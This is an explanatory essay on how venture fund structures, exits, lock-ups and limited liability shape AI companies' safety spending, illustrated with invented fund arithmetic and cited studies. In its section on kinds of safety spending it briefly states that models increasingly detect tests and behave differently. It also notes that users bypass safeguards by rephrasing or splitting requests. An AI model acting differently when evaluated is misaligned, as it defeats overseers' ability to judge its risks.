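# Venture Capital and AI Safety Spending: Why It Comes Late, Who Bears the Cost, and How to Change the Incentives

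## How venture funds work and what counts as safety spending

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. These companies are usually too new and risky to get a bank loan. The investors hope to sell their shares at a large profit within about ten years. Didymus (2026) reports in *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* that US venture investment reached a record $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and that artificial intelligence (AI) companies received almost 83 percent of it.

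An AI company uses its investors' money mainly to make its systems more capable and to sell them. It also does some *safety spending*, meaning the money, computing power, staff time and launch delay that lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. How much safety spending an investor has reason to want depends on how and when the investor gets paid. Nearly all venture funds handle payment the same way, which the industry took several decades to settle on.

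### A brief history

*Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) reports that most business historians date the modern venture capital industry to 1946, when Harvard Business School professor Georges Doriot and a group of Boston civic leaders founded American Research and Development (ARD). ARD sold its own shares to institutions and the public to finance small firms.

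ARD's results were unremarkable for its first decade. In 1957, it invested $70,000 in Digital Equipment Corporation, a new computer maker. The money bought 70 percent of the company's stock, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *General Doriot (l.) and Ken Olsen*. Digital Equipment went public in August 1966, and the magazine Financial History (2023) values ARD's stake after the listing at $38.5 million. By 1971, when ARD distributed the last of the shares, the gain had reached $355 million.

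ARD financed 120 projects in its lifetime, but it beat the Dow Jones index of large American companies only because of one, Digital Equipment. *Organizing Venture Capital* (Hsu and Kenney, 2018) reports that from 1946 to 1971 ARD earned 14.7 percent a year with Digital Equipment and 7.4 percent without it, while the index returned 12.8 percent. *Financial History* gives a higher overall return, 15.8 percent, but the same 7.4 percent without Digital Equipment.

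ARD's legal form did not last. Its shareholders wanted dividends, so ARD had to take cash from young firms that needed it to grow, and it could not pay its staff a competitive share of the gains. Several employees left to start their own funds. They and others chose the limited partnership, which oil prospectors already used. A limited partnership passes profits to investors without a separate tax on the fund, gives the managers a share of the gains, and ends after a set term, usually ten years. One early partnership, Davis & Rock, started in 1961 with about $3 million and had paid out $100 million by 1970.

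Venture funds began to receive large sums only after 1979, when the US Department of Labor ruled that pension managers could put a small part of their money into risky funds without breaching their duty of prudence. Pollman's *Adventure Capital*, a legal history of the industry, cites new commitments of $100 to $200 million a year in the 1970s and more than $4 billion a year in the 1980s.

### One dollar from a pension fund

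Suppose a pension fund puts one dollar into a venture fund of $100 million. The pension fund is a *limited partner*, which means it supplies money but takes no part in managing the fund. University endowments, insurance companies and wealthy individuals invest on the same terms. The *general partner* manages the fund, chooses the companies and often sits on their boards.

The contract between them is fairly standard. Lerner and Nanda describe a fund life of eight to ten years, with possible extensions of a year or two. The general partner has about five years to invest the money and the rest of the term to sell its investments. It collects an annual management fee, often between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of the capital, and *carried interest*, a share of the profits that is typically 20 percent and sometimes as high as 30. At 2 percent a year for ten years, the fee in this example comes to $20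 million, which leaves $80 million for companies, or 80 cents of each dollar from the pension fund. Many real funds lower the fee in later years.

The general partner divides the $80 million equally among ten companies, one of which builds AI systems. Each company gives the fund a 20 percent stake in return for $8 million. The fund receives *convertible preferred shares*, which, unlike the ordinary shares that founders and employees hold, carry a right to be paid first when the company is sold. If a company sells for $10 million, the fund can take back its $8 million before anyone else gets anything. With ordinary shares, it would have received $2 million. If the company sells for $1 billion, the fund converts its shares into ordinary ones and receives 20 percent, or $200 million.

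In practice, a fund rarely hands over the whole sum at once. Investors pay in *rounds*, each large enough to carry the company to an agreed milestone, such as a working product or a first group of paying customers. At each milestone, they learn more about the company's prospects and can refuse to continue. Later rounds are much larger and bring in new investors, who may be mutual funds, corporations or government investment funds. In the first half of 2026, rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture dollars, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). New rounds also shrink the percentage that earlier investors own, which the example leaves out.

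### Why one company decides the result

Lerner and Nanda note that over half the investments of even the most successful venture investors fail, and that a few extreme successes, hard to predict in advance, produce the vast majority of returns. Investors call this pattern the *power law*. The invented fund follows it:

| Companies | Outcome | Sale price of each | Paid to the fund in total |
|---|---|---|---|
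| 5 | Close with nothing left | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | Sell for less than the fund put in | $4 million | $8 million |
| 1 | Sells for a modest price | $30 million | $8 million |
| 1 | Sells well | $120 million | $24 million |
| 1 | The AI company succeeds on a large scale | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 10 | | | $240 million |

The AI company brings in five-sixths of the money. If it had failed as well, the fund would have collected $40 million and the limited partners would have lost 60 cents of every dollar. Instead, the fund repays their $100 million and has $140 million of profit to divide. The general partner takes 20 percent of that, or $28 million, and the limited partners receive $212 million, so the pension fund gets back $2.12 for every dollar it invested.

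The same table shows why a general partner focuses on large successes. Rescuing all five failures, so that each returned its $8 million, would add $40 million to the fund. Selling the AI company for $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion would add the same amount. Since nobody knows at the start which company will be the large success, the general partner has reason to look for that potential in all ten. Pollman concludes that venture investors in general seek companies that could create or overturn an entire market and are not interested in businesses that would merely become profitable.

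Carried interest ties the manager's pay to such successes, though less tightly than one might expect. Lerner and Nanda cite a study by Metrick and Yasuda, which found that more than $23 of every $100 from limited partners ends up with the fund's managers. Almost two-thirds of that income comes from the management fee, which the general partner collects however the fund performs. But to keep collecting fees, a general partner must raise another fund, and a record of large exits helps greatly with that.

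### Turning shares into cash

An *exit* is an event in which an investor turns shares into cash. The best-known kind is a stock-market listing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). That was the largest listing in history, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) describes Anthropic as the first major AI lab to list.

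Few companies can follow. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook considers the market for listings still shut to all but a very select group (Garfinkle, 2026, *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*). Takeovers are far more common, but many sellers have had to accept low prices. Airtable, a software company that investors valued at $11.7 billion in 2021, sold for $1.28 billion.

An investor can also sell its shares to another investor while the company stays private. Prices can be low here too. Dina reports an average discount of 59.1 percent on companies that last raised money in 2021. A newer route is a buyout tied to a licensing deal. A large company hires a startup's leading staff and pays to use its technology, and the startup uses that payment to buy out its investors. The startup may continue under the same name with fewer people.

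### Costs that fall on others

A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning earns more from its guests, but the neighbours lose sleep. Their lost sleep is an *external cost*, which is a cost that falls on people who neither took part in the decision nor receive compensation for it. If the bar had to compensate the neighbours, it would count the music as an expense and might turn it down.

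AI systems can cause harm in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the example of a system that lets people make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim, who was never a customer, suffers the psychological and social harm. The report adds that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

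*Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose someone buys $1,000 of shares in a bus company, a bus crashes, and a court awards the injured more than the company owns. The company goes bankrupt and the shareholder loses the $1,000, but the injured cannot claim the shareholder's house or savings. The rule has a good justification, since few people would buy shares if each purchase put all their property at risk. It also means that some victims are not fully compensated, because a company can pay only what its assets and insurance allow (its *liability cap*).

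In the example, limited liability caps the venture fund's loss on the AI company at $8 million, but the fund's potential gain has no cap. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further damage costs the fund nothing.

### The kinds of safety spending

Safety spending covers very different kinds of work, most of which Bengio and colleagues describe in detail. The first is *testing before release*. Developers give a system standard sets of tasks, check whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and employ "red teams" to attack it as an adversary would. These tests have become less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

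*Safeguards* are the barriers developers build into or around a system. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and restrict some functions to users whose identity they have checked. Users can still get past many of these barriers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, so developers use several at once.

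*Monitoring* means continuously observing a system after release, so that the company can notice misuse and close the accounts responsible. *Incident response* means finding the cause when something goes wrong, repairing or withdrawing the system, and reporting the case. Withdrawal can be expensive when other businesses have built products on the system. *Long-term research* is work on unanswered questions, such as how a particular input leads a model to a particular output.

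Some safety work pays for itself. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, which gives a company a commercial reason to prevent failures its customers would notice. Safety work can be roughly sorted by whether it helps sales by asking who would be worse off without it, though Bengio and colleagues do not sort it this way.

| Kind of spending | Work that also helps sales | Work that mainly protects outsiders |
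|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Checking that answers are accurate and code runs | Checking for help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Safeguards | Preventing leaks of a customer's data | Refusing to make sexual images of real people |
| Monitoring | Detecting faults and stolen accounts | Detecting users who defraud or harass others |
| Incident response | Restoring service to customers | Warning and compensating people who are not customers |
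| Long-term research | Making models follow instructions more reliably | Understanding and controlling future, more capable models |

Testing and incident response therefore fall into both categories, while monitoring for misuse and most long-term research mainly protect outsiders. The boundary is not sharp, because a business may refuse to buy from a supplier whose system has helped criminals, in which case protecting outsiders also helps sales. But a company's total safety budget is a poor guide to how well it protects outsiders, since most of the money could be spent on the work in the middle column.

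Companies do sometimes pay for work in the right-hand column. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A launch delay is perhaps the hardest item to justify to an investor, because the company risks losing customers to a less careful competitor while it runs more tests.

### The claim about timing

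The argument that venture funding makes safety spending too small or too late depends on the claim that a fund gains from capability by the time it exits, while much of the harm appears later. Suppose the fund in the example buys its stake in the AI company in year three and sells in year eight. A more capable model raises the sale price in year eight. A harm that comes to light in year ten falls on the victims and on whoever owns the company by then.

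The claim could be wrong in several ways. Harm may appear early enough to hurt the seller, or companies without venture investors may spend just as little on safety. Buyers may also foresee the harm and pay less for the shares, so that the seller bears part of the cost. Anthropic's buyers had some warning. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of AI. How much this warning lowered the share price, if at all, is unknown.

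## Who decides on safety spending, and how soon they sell

A fund that sells in year eight has little reason to worry about a harm discovered in year ten. Its early exit affects safety spending only if the fund can influence the company's budget, and in the example it owns just a fifth of the shares. Founders, other investors and suppliers of computing power also influence the budget, and they may not sell when the fund does.

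### Finding who can stop a safety project

A startup's head of safety might want to delay a new model by three months to test whether it could help with cyberattacks. The chief executive can normally approve the delay alone. It is harder to find out who could replace the chief executive, block the delay or make it unaffordable.

The board of directors appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. The company's charter and shareholder agreements set out who chooses each director. If the founders choose two directors, the investors choose two and both sides must agree on a fifth, the fifth casts the deciding vote when the two sides disagree about a delay. A shareholder's percentage of the shares may not match its percentage of the votes, because some companies give their founders shares with ten votes each and some issue shares with no votes.

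Investors with preferred shares can usually veto a new share issue or a sale of the company, and some can also veto the annual budget. A veto cannot force a company to do anything, but an investor can ask for an earlier release in return for consenting to new shares.

When a startup needs to raise money soon, an investor who does not yet own any shares may have more influence than the board over whether it takes time for safety tests. A startup that has $24 million and loses $2 million a month can last twelve months. If a new funding round takes six months to arrange, the startup has six months to produce something that impresses investors, and three months of safety tests would use up half of that time.

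A supplier of computing power can have a similar hold over a company. Its hold depends on minimum payments, its right to suspend service, and whether it also owns shares or sells a competing model. A company that must pay for computers whether or not it has a product to sell loses more from every month of delay. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which presumably includes contracts other than leases.

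For each person or firm that turns up in this search, it remains to find the earliest date on which they can sell.

### Four kinds of company

Who decides on safety spending, and how soon they sell their shares, varies a good deal with a company's age and owners. A *seed-stage* startup is raising its first substantial money from outside investors.

| Company | Who can usually delay or cut safety work | Main pressure on the budget | When investors can sell |
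|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-stage startup | The founders, and an investor with a board seat | Cash may run out before the next round | Usually after several years, and often never |
| Late-stage private company | Founders with extra votes, and large investors through vetoes and new rounds | The next round should bring a higher share price | In private share sales, or after a listing |
| Developer backed by a technology group | The group's managers if it owns the developer, otherwise the group as a supplier | The group wants to sell products, chips or cloud services | Whenever it suits the group, which has no fixed term |
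| Listed developer | The directors and whoever elects them | Share price, regular financial results and spending commitments | On any trading day, once restrictions on early sales end |

Most of the money goes to late-stage companies. AI companies received about $428 billion of US venture investment in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, which together equal more than two-fifths of that sum. Many of the investors in rounds of this size, such as mutual funds and corporations, do not have to close after ten years. An argument about ten-year funds may therefore apply to many AI startups but explain only a small part of AI investment.

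A technology group that owns a developer outright, as Google owns DeepMind, can set the developer's safety budget directly. A group with a minority stake has less formal power. Anthropic belongs in two rows of the table because, when it listed, it also sold $26.0 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). These shares carry almost no voting rights. But several of the buyers sell chips or cloud services that Anthropic depends on, so they can earn money from its growth without selling a share.

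### Whether investors restrain founders or push them

Since the 1990s, the standard account in economics and law has been that venture investors use their power to monitor founders. An investor knows less about a startup than its founders do, and founders who already have the money could run the company for their own benefit. Investors protect themselves by investing in rounds, holding preferred shares and sitting on the board. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites some evidence for this account. In one study, companies with venture funding were more than twice as likely to change their chief executive, and in another, replacing the founders improved a company's performance.

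The law professors Broughman and Wansley doubt that the account still fits. Founders now control more boards, own more of their companies and stay longer as chief executives than in earlier decades. About 30 percent of venture-backed companies that go public have a class of shares with extra votes, up from under 10 percent in the 1990s and 2000s. Investors also failed to prevent misconduct at the ride-hailing company Uber, the office company WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

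Lerner and Nanda share part of this concern, although Lerner helped to develop the monitor account. They list the weaker emphasis on governance as one of the venture industry's three main problems, and they consider competition between funds a possible cause. A founder with several offers can pick the investor who demands the least control. Broughman and Wansley think competition is only part of the explanation. They reason that if an investor's supervision makes a company more valuable, founders should also want it at the right price.

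Their own explanation starts from the power law, under which a fund can survive many failures. A founder usually has most of their savings and working life in one company. The invented fund from the previous section shows how this divides fund and founder. The fund can take back its $8 million before the founder gets anything. Assume that the founder of its AI company owns the other four-fifths and must choose between selling the company for $30 million and a risky expansion. The expansion has a 5 percent chance of making the company worth $1 billion and a 95 percent chance of leaving nothing.

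| | Sell now | Expand |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | $8 million for certain | 5 percent chance of $200 million, or $10 million on average |
| Founder | $22 million for certain | 5 percent chance of $800 million, or $40 million on average |

The fund prefers to expand, since it gains $2 million on average and has nine other companies if this one fails. The founder gains $18 million on average but ends up with nothing 19 times out of 20, so many founders would take the $22 million. Broughman and Wansley quote one investor as saying, "I sell jet fuel, and some people don't want to build a jet."

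Broughman and Wansley argue that investors overcome this reluctance with an unspoken bargain in which the founder agrees to the riskier plan and the investors make its possible outcomes easier to bear. If the company grows, they let the founder sell some shares early. If it struggles, the founder keeps the job, and if it fails, they help arrange a soft landing, such as a sale to a company that hires the team. They also avoid suing founders or criticising them in public. In the example, a founder who could first sell shares for $5 million might well accept the expansion.

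Preferred shares push in the same direction. In a $10 million sale, they leave the founder $2 million instead of $8 million, while in a $1 billion sale they cost the founder nothing. Monitor theorists see preferred shares as a way to attract founders who are confident in their work. Broughman and Wansley argue that they also make a small success less attractive to founders and a gamble more attractive.

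The expansion might involve releasing an AI model before testing is finished. If the model then harms outsiders, their losses appear in neither column of the table, and the bargain between fund and founder doesn't account for them. Broughman and Wansley conclude that people outside the bargain bear risks without compensation. They support this with a theoretical model and examples of well-known startups, but they do not measure how often investors persuade a cautious founder to take more risk, or what happens to safety budgets when they do.

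The older account offers outsiders little more protection, because a monitor who stops a founder from wasting money may also regard a three-month launch delay as a waste. Weaker supervision does not always reduce safety spending, since a cautious founder with firm control can pay for tests that investors dislike. Broughman and Wansley add that a founder's votes alone do not determine who decides. It also matters whether the founder has sold shares early, to whom, and what the buyers expected in return.

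### How a fund's age affects its choices

If early exits matter, a fund with three years left should behave differently from one with eight. Barrot (2014) tested this in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* by looking at which companies funds choose. Outside buyers know less about a young company than its investors do and may offer too little for it, so a fund that must sell soon has reason to choose companies that buyers can already judge. In a perfect market, a fund could always sell a young company at a fair price, and the time left would make no difference.

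Barrot's sample covers 3,435 North American funds that made 46,673 first investments in 19,607 companies between 1980 and 2010. Since nearly all such funds end after about ten years, a fund's age when it invests shows roughly how much time it has left. Barrot compared funds with one another and also followed each fund as it aged. The second comparison matters because some managers might prefer older companies throughout a fund's life.

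Funds past their third year chose companies that were, on average, 3.5 years older and half a funding round further along than those younger funds chose. They were 9 percentage points less likely to choose an early-stage company. The link between fund age and company age remained after Barrot accounted for differences between funds and between years. It did not appear among funds run by large corporations or funds that reinvest their profits indefinitely, which usually don't have to close by a set date. That makes the deadline a more convincing explanation than some other effect of fund age.

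In the published version of the study, Barrot (2017) also reports that companies chosen by funds with more time left increased their patents significantly more than other companies did. These funds may have found more inventive companies, or just younger ones that were still building up their patents.

None of this measures safety spending, and patents are a poor substitute for it. A company can patent a faster training method that makes its models no safer, and testing a model for dangerous abilities rarely leads to a patent. Barrot studied which companies funds choose, not what funds ask of them afterwards. An ageing fund might even choose companies with larger safety teams, because it favours older companies, which tend to be bigger.

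*The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds* (Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of Israel discussion paper, examines 1,043 first investments in Israeli seed-stage startups, each with a single venture investor. Of these startups, 23.5 percent reached a listing or takeover. For each additional year of the fund's age at the time of investment, that chance was as much as 5 percentage points lower, and the fund made 27 percent fewer further investments. The likelihood that the fund had a seat on the startup's board, 73 percent on average, also fell by about a tenth with each year.

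The pattern arises partly because experienced founders prefer younger funds, so older funds may end up with weaker startups. But the decline in board seats remained after the researchers controlled for signs of startup quality, which suggests that managers of ageing funds have less time for new companies. The finding on board seats comes from the Israeli data, while less complete US data showed the same decline in exits and further investments.

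An ageing fund is less likely to have a representative present when the board discusses a delay for safety work, and less likely to pay for the extra months. The startup will need a new investor sooner, and that investor may be more patient or less.

### Why a ten-year fund may sell within two years

A fund may hold a company for much less than the fund's ten-year life. For example, a fund in its sixth year can buy shares in a company that plans to go public the following year. In Barrot's sample, funds made about a third of their investments after their third year, and half of all exits came within a fund's first six years.

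A strong market also speeds up sales. In the 2014 version of his paper, Barrot found that a fund's age had less effect on its investment choices after technology shares had risen unusually fast, probably because funds expected to resell even young companies quickly. General partners also have reason to sell quickly because they typically raise a new fund every three to five years. A buyout tied to a licensing deal can be faster still. In 2024, one such deal with Google paid out investors in Character.AI, a chatbot company, about 17 months after its main funding round.

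Investors in Anthropic's last round before its listing also had a short wait for a public market. The company announced the $65 billion round on 28 May 2026, and its shares began trading less than six months later. The terms of the listing determine how soon those investors can sell.

### What a listing changes

According to Anthropic, its offering came to $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, and $91.6 billion of that went to the company. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares, for just under $2 billion. The listing gave nearly all earlier investors a way to sell their shares later, but not an immediate exit.

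The delay comes from *lock-ups*, agreements by which existing shareholders promise not to sell for a set time after a listing. They prevent a flood of shares from pushing down the price at the start. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the dates on which these holders may begin to sell:

| Date | Most shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million, held by current and former staff and by directors and officers who are not founders |
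| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow over the next year. The first release mainly benefits staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that a draft of the prospectus limited their early sales to 10 percent of the group's restricted shares. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has yet to issue, and only about a tenth can be sold by 2 February. An investor who bought in May 2026 could thus sell everything within about a year and a half, but will care a good deal about the share price in 2027. So will many employees, possibly including those who work on safety. They could lose money from a launch delay in 2027,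 but might not from a harm that nobody notices until 2029.

After the listing, no single investor can pressure Anthropic by threatening to withhold the next round. The company already had $131 billion on hand before it listed, by Mowshowitz's account, and now has much more. Buyers of the listed shares cannot dismiss the management either, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. But shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic must also keep paying for computing power whatever its share price.

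Research on other listed companies gives mixed evidence about this pressure. Barrot cites a 1998 study by Bushee, who found that managers were more likely to cut research to reverse a fall in earnings when frequent traders owned much of the company. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales argued in 2013 that large institutional shareholders can encourage innovation, because they make risky projects less dangerous to a manager's career. Like research, safety work costs money now and brings any benefit later. When the benefit goes mainly to outsiders, managers under pressure have even less reason to protect safety work from cuts.

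A listing also requires a company to disclose more to the public, though the disclosures are written for investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, the company would slow its development only if the whole industry did. This is one commentator's view, but a company trying to sell shares has reason not to dwell on costs that buyers would dislike.

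OpenAI is still private. In June 2026, it filed confidential papers for a listing but said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

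Employees have already been able to sell shares. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Anthropic staff sold less in early 2026 than the $5 to $6 billion of shares that investors were reportedly ready to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing. People who set or carry out a safety budget may therefore have sold some of their shares years before the venture funds do, or may be holding them for a higher price.

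Altman's explanation fits the idea that a private company can delay a listing for safety reasons. But it is the company's own account, and the decision could have had other reasons. It also concerns only the listing, not the release of any model. OpenAI still needs money. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted by O'Brien, said in June that the company had few other places to find the enormous sums it needs to cover its costs.

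## Calculating whether safety spending pays

An AI company is considering three more months of tests before it releases a model. The tests cost money now, and rivals will win some of the company's customers in the meantime. In return, the model becomes less likely to cause a particular harm. Two formulas compare what the tests are worth to the investors and to society as a whole:

Value to investors = r × min(D, A) × (q + (1 − q)k) − c − d

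Value to society = r × D − c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Fall in the probability of the harm | 2 or 30 percentage points |
| D | Size of the harm | 2,000 or 100 |
| A | Liability cap, the most the company can pay | 200 |
| q | Chance that the harm, if it happens, comes to light before the investors exit | 0.25 |
| k | *Exit pricing*, the share of not-yet-revealed expected liability that buyers deduct from the price | 0.5 |
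| c | Direct cost of the safety work | 10 |
| d | Value lost to rivals through the delay | 15 |

Dollar amounts are in millions. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and none is an estimate for a real company.

The term min(D, A) is the smaller of D and A. The part in brackets is the share of the liability that the investors bear. In a quarter of cases, they still own the shares when the harm comes to light, and they bear the full liability. In the other three quarters, they have already sold, but the buyers deducted half of the expected liability from the price. The investors' share is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, or 62.5 percent, compared with 100 percent for an owner who never sells.

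The formula covers all the shareholders together. A fund with a fifth of the shares gains or loses a fifth of each amount, so it has the same reason as the group to support or oppose the tests.

### Two harms compared

The *likely moderate harm*, such as a wave of fraud against people who are not customers, would cost $100 million. The tests lower its probability from 50 to 20 percent, which reduces the expected harm by $30 million. Society pays $10 million for the tests and comes out $20 million ahead. A permanent owner also loses $15 million to rivals because of the delay, but still gains $5 million. The exiting investors count only 62.5 percent of the $30 million, or $18.75 million. The tests and the delay together cost $25 million, so the investors lose $6.25 million.

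In the *rare large harm* case, the tests cut the probability of a $2 billion harm from 5 to 3 percent. The expected harm falls by $40 million, and society gains a net $30 million. But the company could pay only $200 million, so its expected liability falls by $4 million. Even a permanent owner loses $21 million on the tests.

| | Rare large harm | Rare large harm without the liability cap | Likely moderate harm |
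|---|---|---|---|
| Society | +30 | +30 | +20 |
| Permanent owner | −21 | +15 | +5 |
| Exiting investors | −22.5 | 0 | −6.25 |

When the harm is rare and large, the liability cap causes most of the shortfall. If investors had to keep their shares forever, their result would improve by only $1.5 million, and they would still reject the tests. When the harm is moderate and likely, the cap makes no difference because the company can pay the $100 million, and the early exit determines the investors' decision. An assessment of a real company should therefore establish early on whether the harm would exceed what the company could pay.

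The result for the likely moderate harm is sensitive to the numbers. If the delay cost less than $8.75 million, the exiting investors would gain from the tests too. They would also gain if the harm cost the company more than about $33 million in lost business on top of its liability. The formula leaves out lost business, so it understates the reward for preventing failures that customers would notice.

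### When a company cannot pay

Economists call a person or company *judgment-proof* if they could not pay in full what a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why such parties may take too little care, or take up activities they should avoid altogether. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million of assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

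In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L is the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected losses by exactly one dollar. An injurer who has assets y smaller than L, and who considers only the average outcome, minimises x + p(x)y instead. Such an injurer takes too little care, and one with very few assets takes none.

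Whether safety spending pays also depends on the liability rule. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, so care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Under a *negligence* rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so enough care removes the liability. Shavell found that this makes the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence.

The formula above assumes strict liability. If courts instead followed a negligence rule and accepted the three months of tests as sufficient care, the tests would save the company its whole expected liability. With the rare large harm, the saving would be $10 million (5 percent of $200 million) rather than $4 million, which is still less than the $25 million the tests cost. With the likely moderate harm, it would be $50 million rather than $30 million, and the exiting investors would gain $6.25 million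 instead of losing the same amount. But the tests protect a company in this way only if it knows in advance which tests a court will accept, which is doubtful for a new kind of AI system.

Shavell's comparison of the two rules also assumes that care takes effort rather than money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Safety work takes both money and time, so theory alone doesn't show which rule is better for AI companies.

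*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1990 argument by Beard that bankruptcy can make care cheaper for a company's owners. If a harm bankrupts the company, the money it spent on tests would otherwise have gone to the victims, so the tests cost the owners nothing. With the rare large harm, the company still has a 3 percent chance of bankruptcy after the tests. The owners save, on average, 3 percent of the $10 million, or $300,000, which is far too little to change the decision. Trout notes that this effect matters less the rarer the harm is.

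Trout also examined whether leading AI developers are judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout grouped Anthropic with the startups but considered it the most likely of them to be able to raise more money. Anthropic's cash holdings have since grown so large that this grouping is out of date.

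Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks that inability to pay is less important for the largest developers than other problems, such as the race for market share and overconfident founders. But an AI system could cause more than $20 billion in damage. An article in Lawfare argues that no single company could cover a sufficiently large catastrophe. For comparison, it cites the $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

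### A very large company and a very large harm

A liability cap can weaken even a very large company's incentive to prevent harm. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, imagines an AI company worth $800 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion harm. Preventing that harm is worth $500 million to society. Baker assumes that the company would go bankrupt at $400 billion of damages, because much of its value is goodwill that it could not use to pay victims. Preventing the harm is therefore worth only $40 million to the company, or 8 percent of what it is worth to society.

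The company has only 8 percent of the incentive it should have, but it still spends 38 percent of the right amount on safety. The shortfall in spending is smaller because Baker assumes that the first dollars of safety spending reduce risk the most. The results fit a curve on which every $20 million cuts the remaining risk by 90 percent. On this curve, the company spends $13.3 million, while society's interest would justify $35.2 million.

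However, society still faces an expected loss of about $109 million at the company's preferred level of spending, compared with $8.7 million if the company spent the missing $22 million. (Baker gives the first figure as $122 million, which seems to include the $13.3 million of spending.) A safety budget can therefore look fairly close to the right size and still leave outsiders with more than twelve times as much risk as it should.

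Baker probably understates the company's incentive. If $400 billion of damages bankrupts the company, its shareholders lose the whole $800 billion. Preventing the harm is then worth $80 million to them, and on the same curve they would want to spend about $19 million, still well below $35.2 million. The worked example needs a similar correction if the business is worth more to its shareholders than it could pay to victims. They might, for example, stand to lose $1 billion, the sale price of the successful AI company in the invented fund. In the case of the rare large harm, a permanent owner would then lose $5 million by paying for the tests, rather than $21 million, and would still reject them.

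Baker's model includes no rivals, delays or early exits, so the company underspends only because of the cap. It would do so even if its owners never sold a share.

### Harm that is years away

Investors value a dollar of future harm at less than a dollar today, because they can invest money in the meantime. The worked example has so far ignored this difference. At a return of 20 percent a year, $13.4 million grows to $40 million in six years, so an investor who expects that return will pay at most $13.4 million today to avoid a $40 million loss six years away. Converting future amounts into today's money is called *discounting*. At 3 percent a year, a low rate that might suit a public project, avoiding the same loss is worth $33.5 million today. Both rates are illustrations.

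Discounting can reverse a decision to spend on safety even if the owner never sells. Such an owner might spend $25 million today to avoid $30 million of expected liability from the likely moderate harm. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, this is not worthwhile if the liability is more than a year away. At 3 percent, it is worthwhile even if the liability is about six years away.

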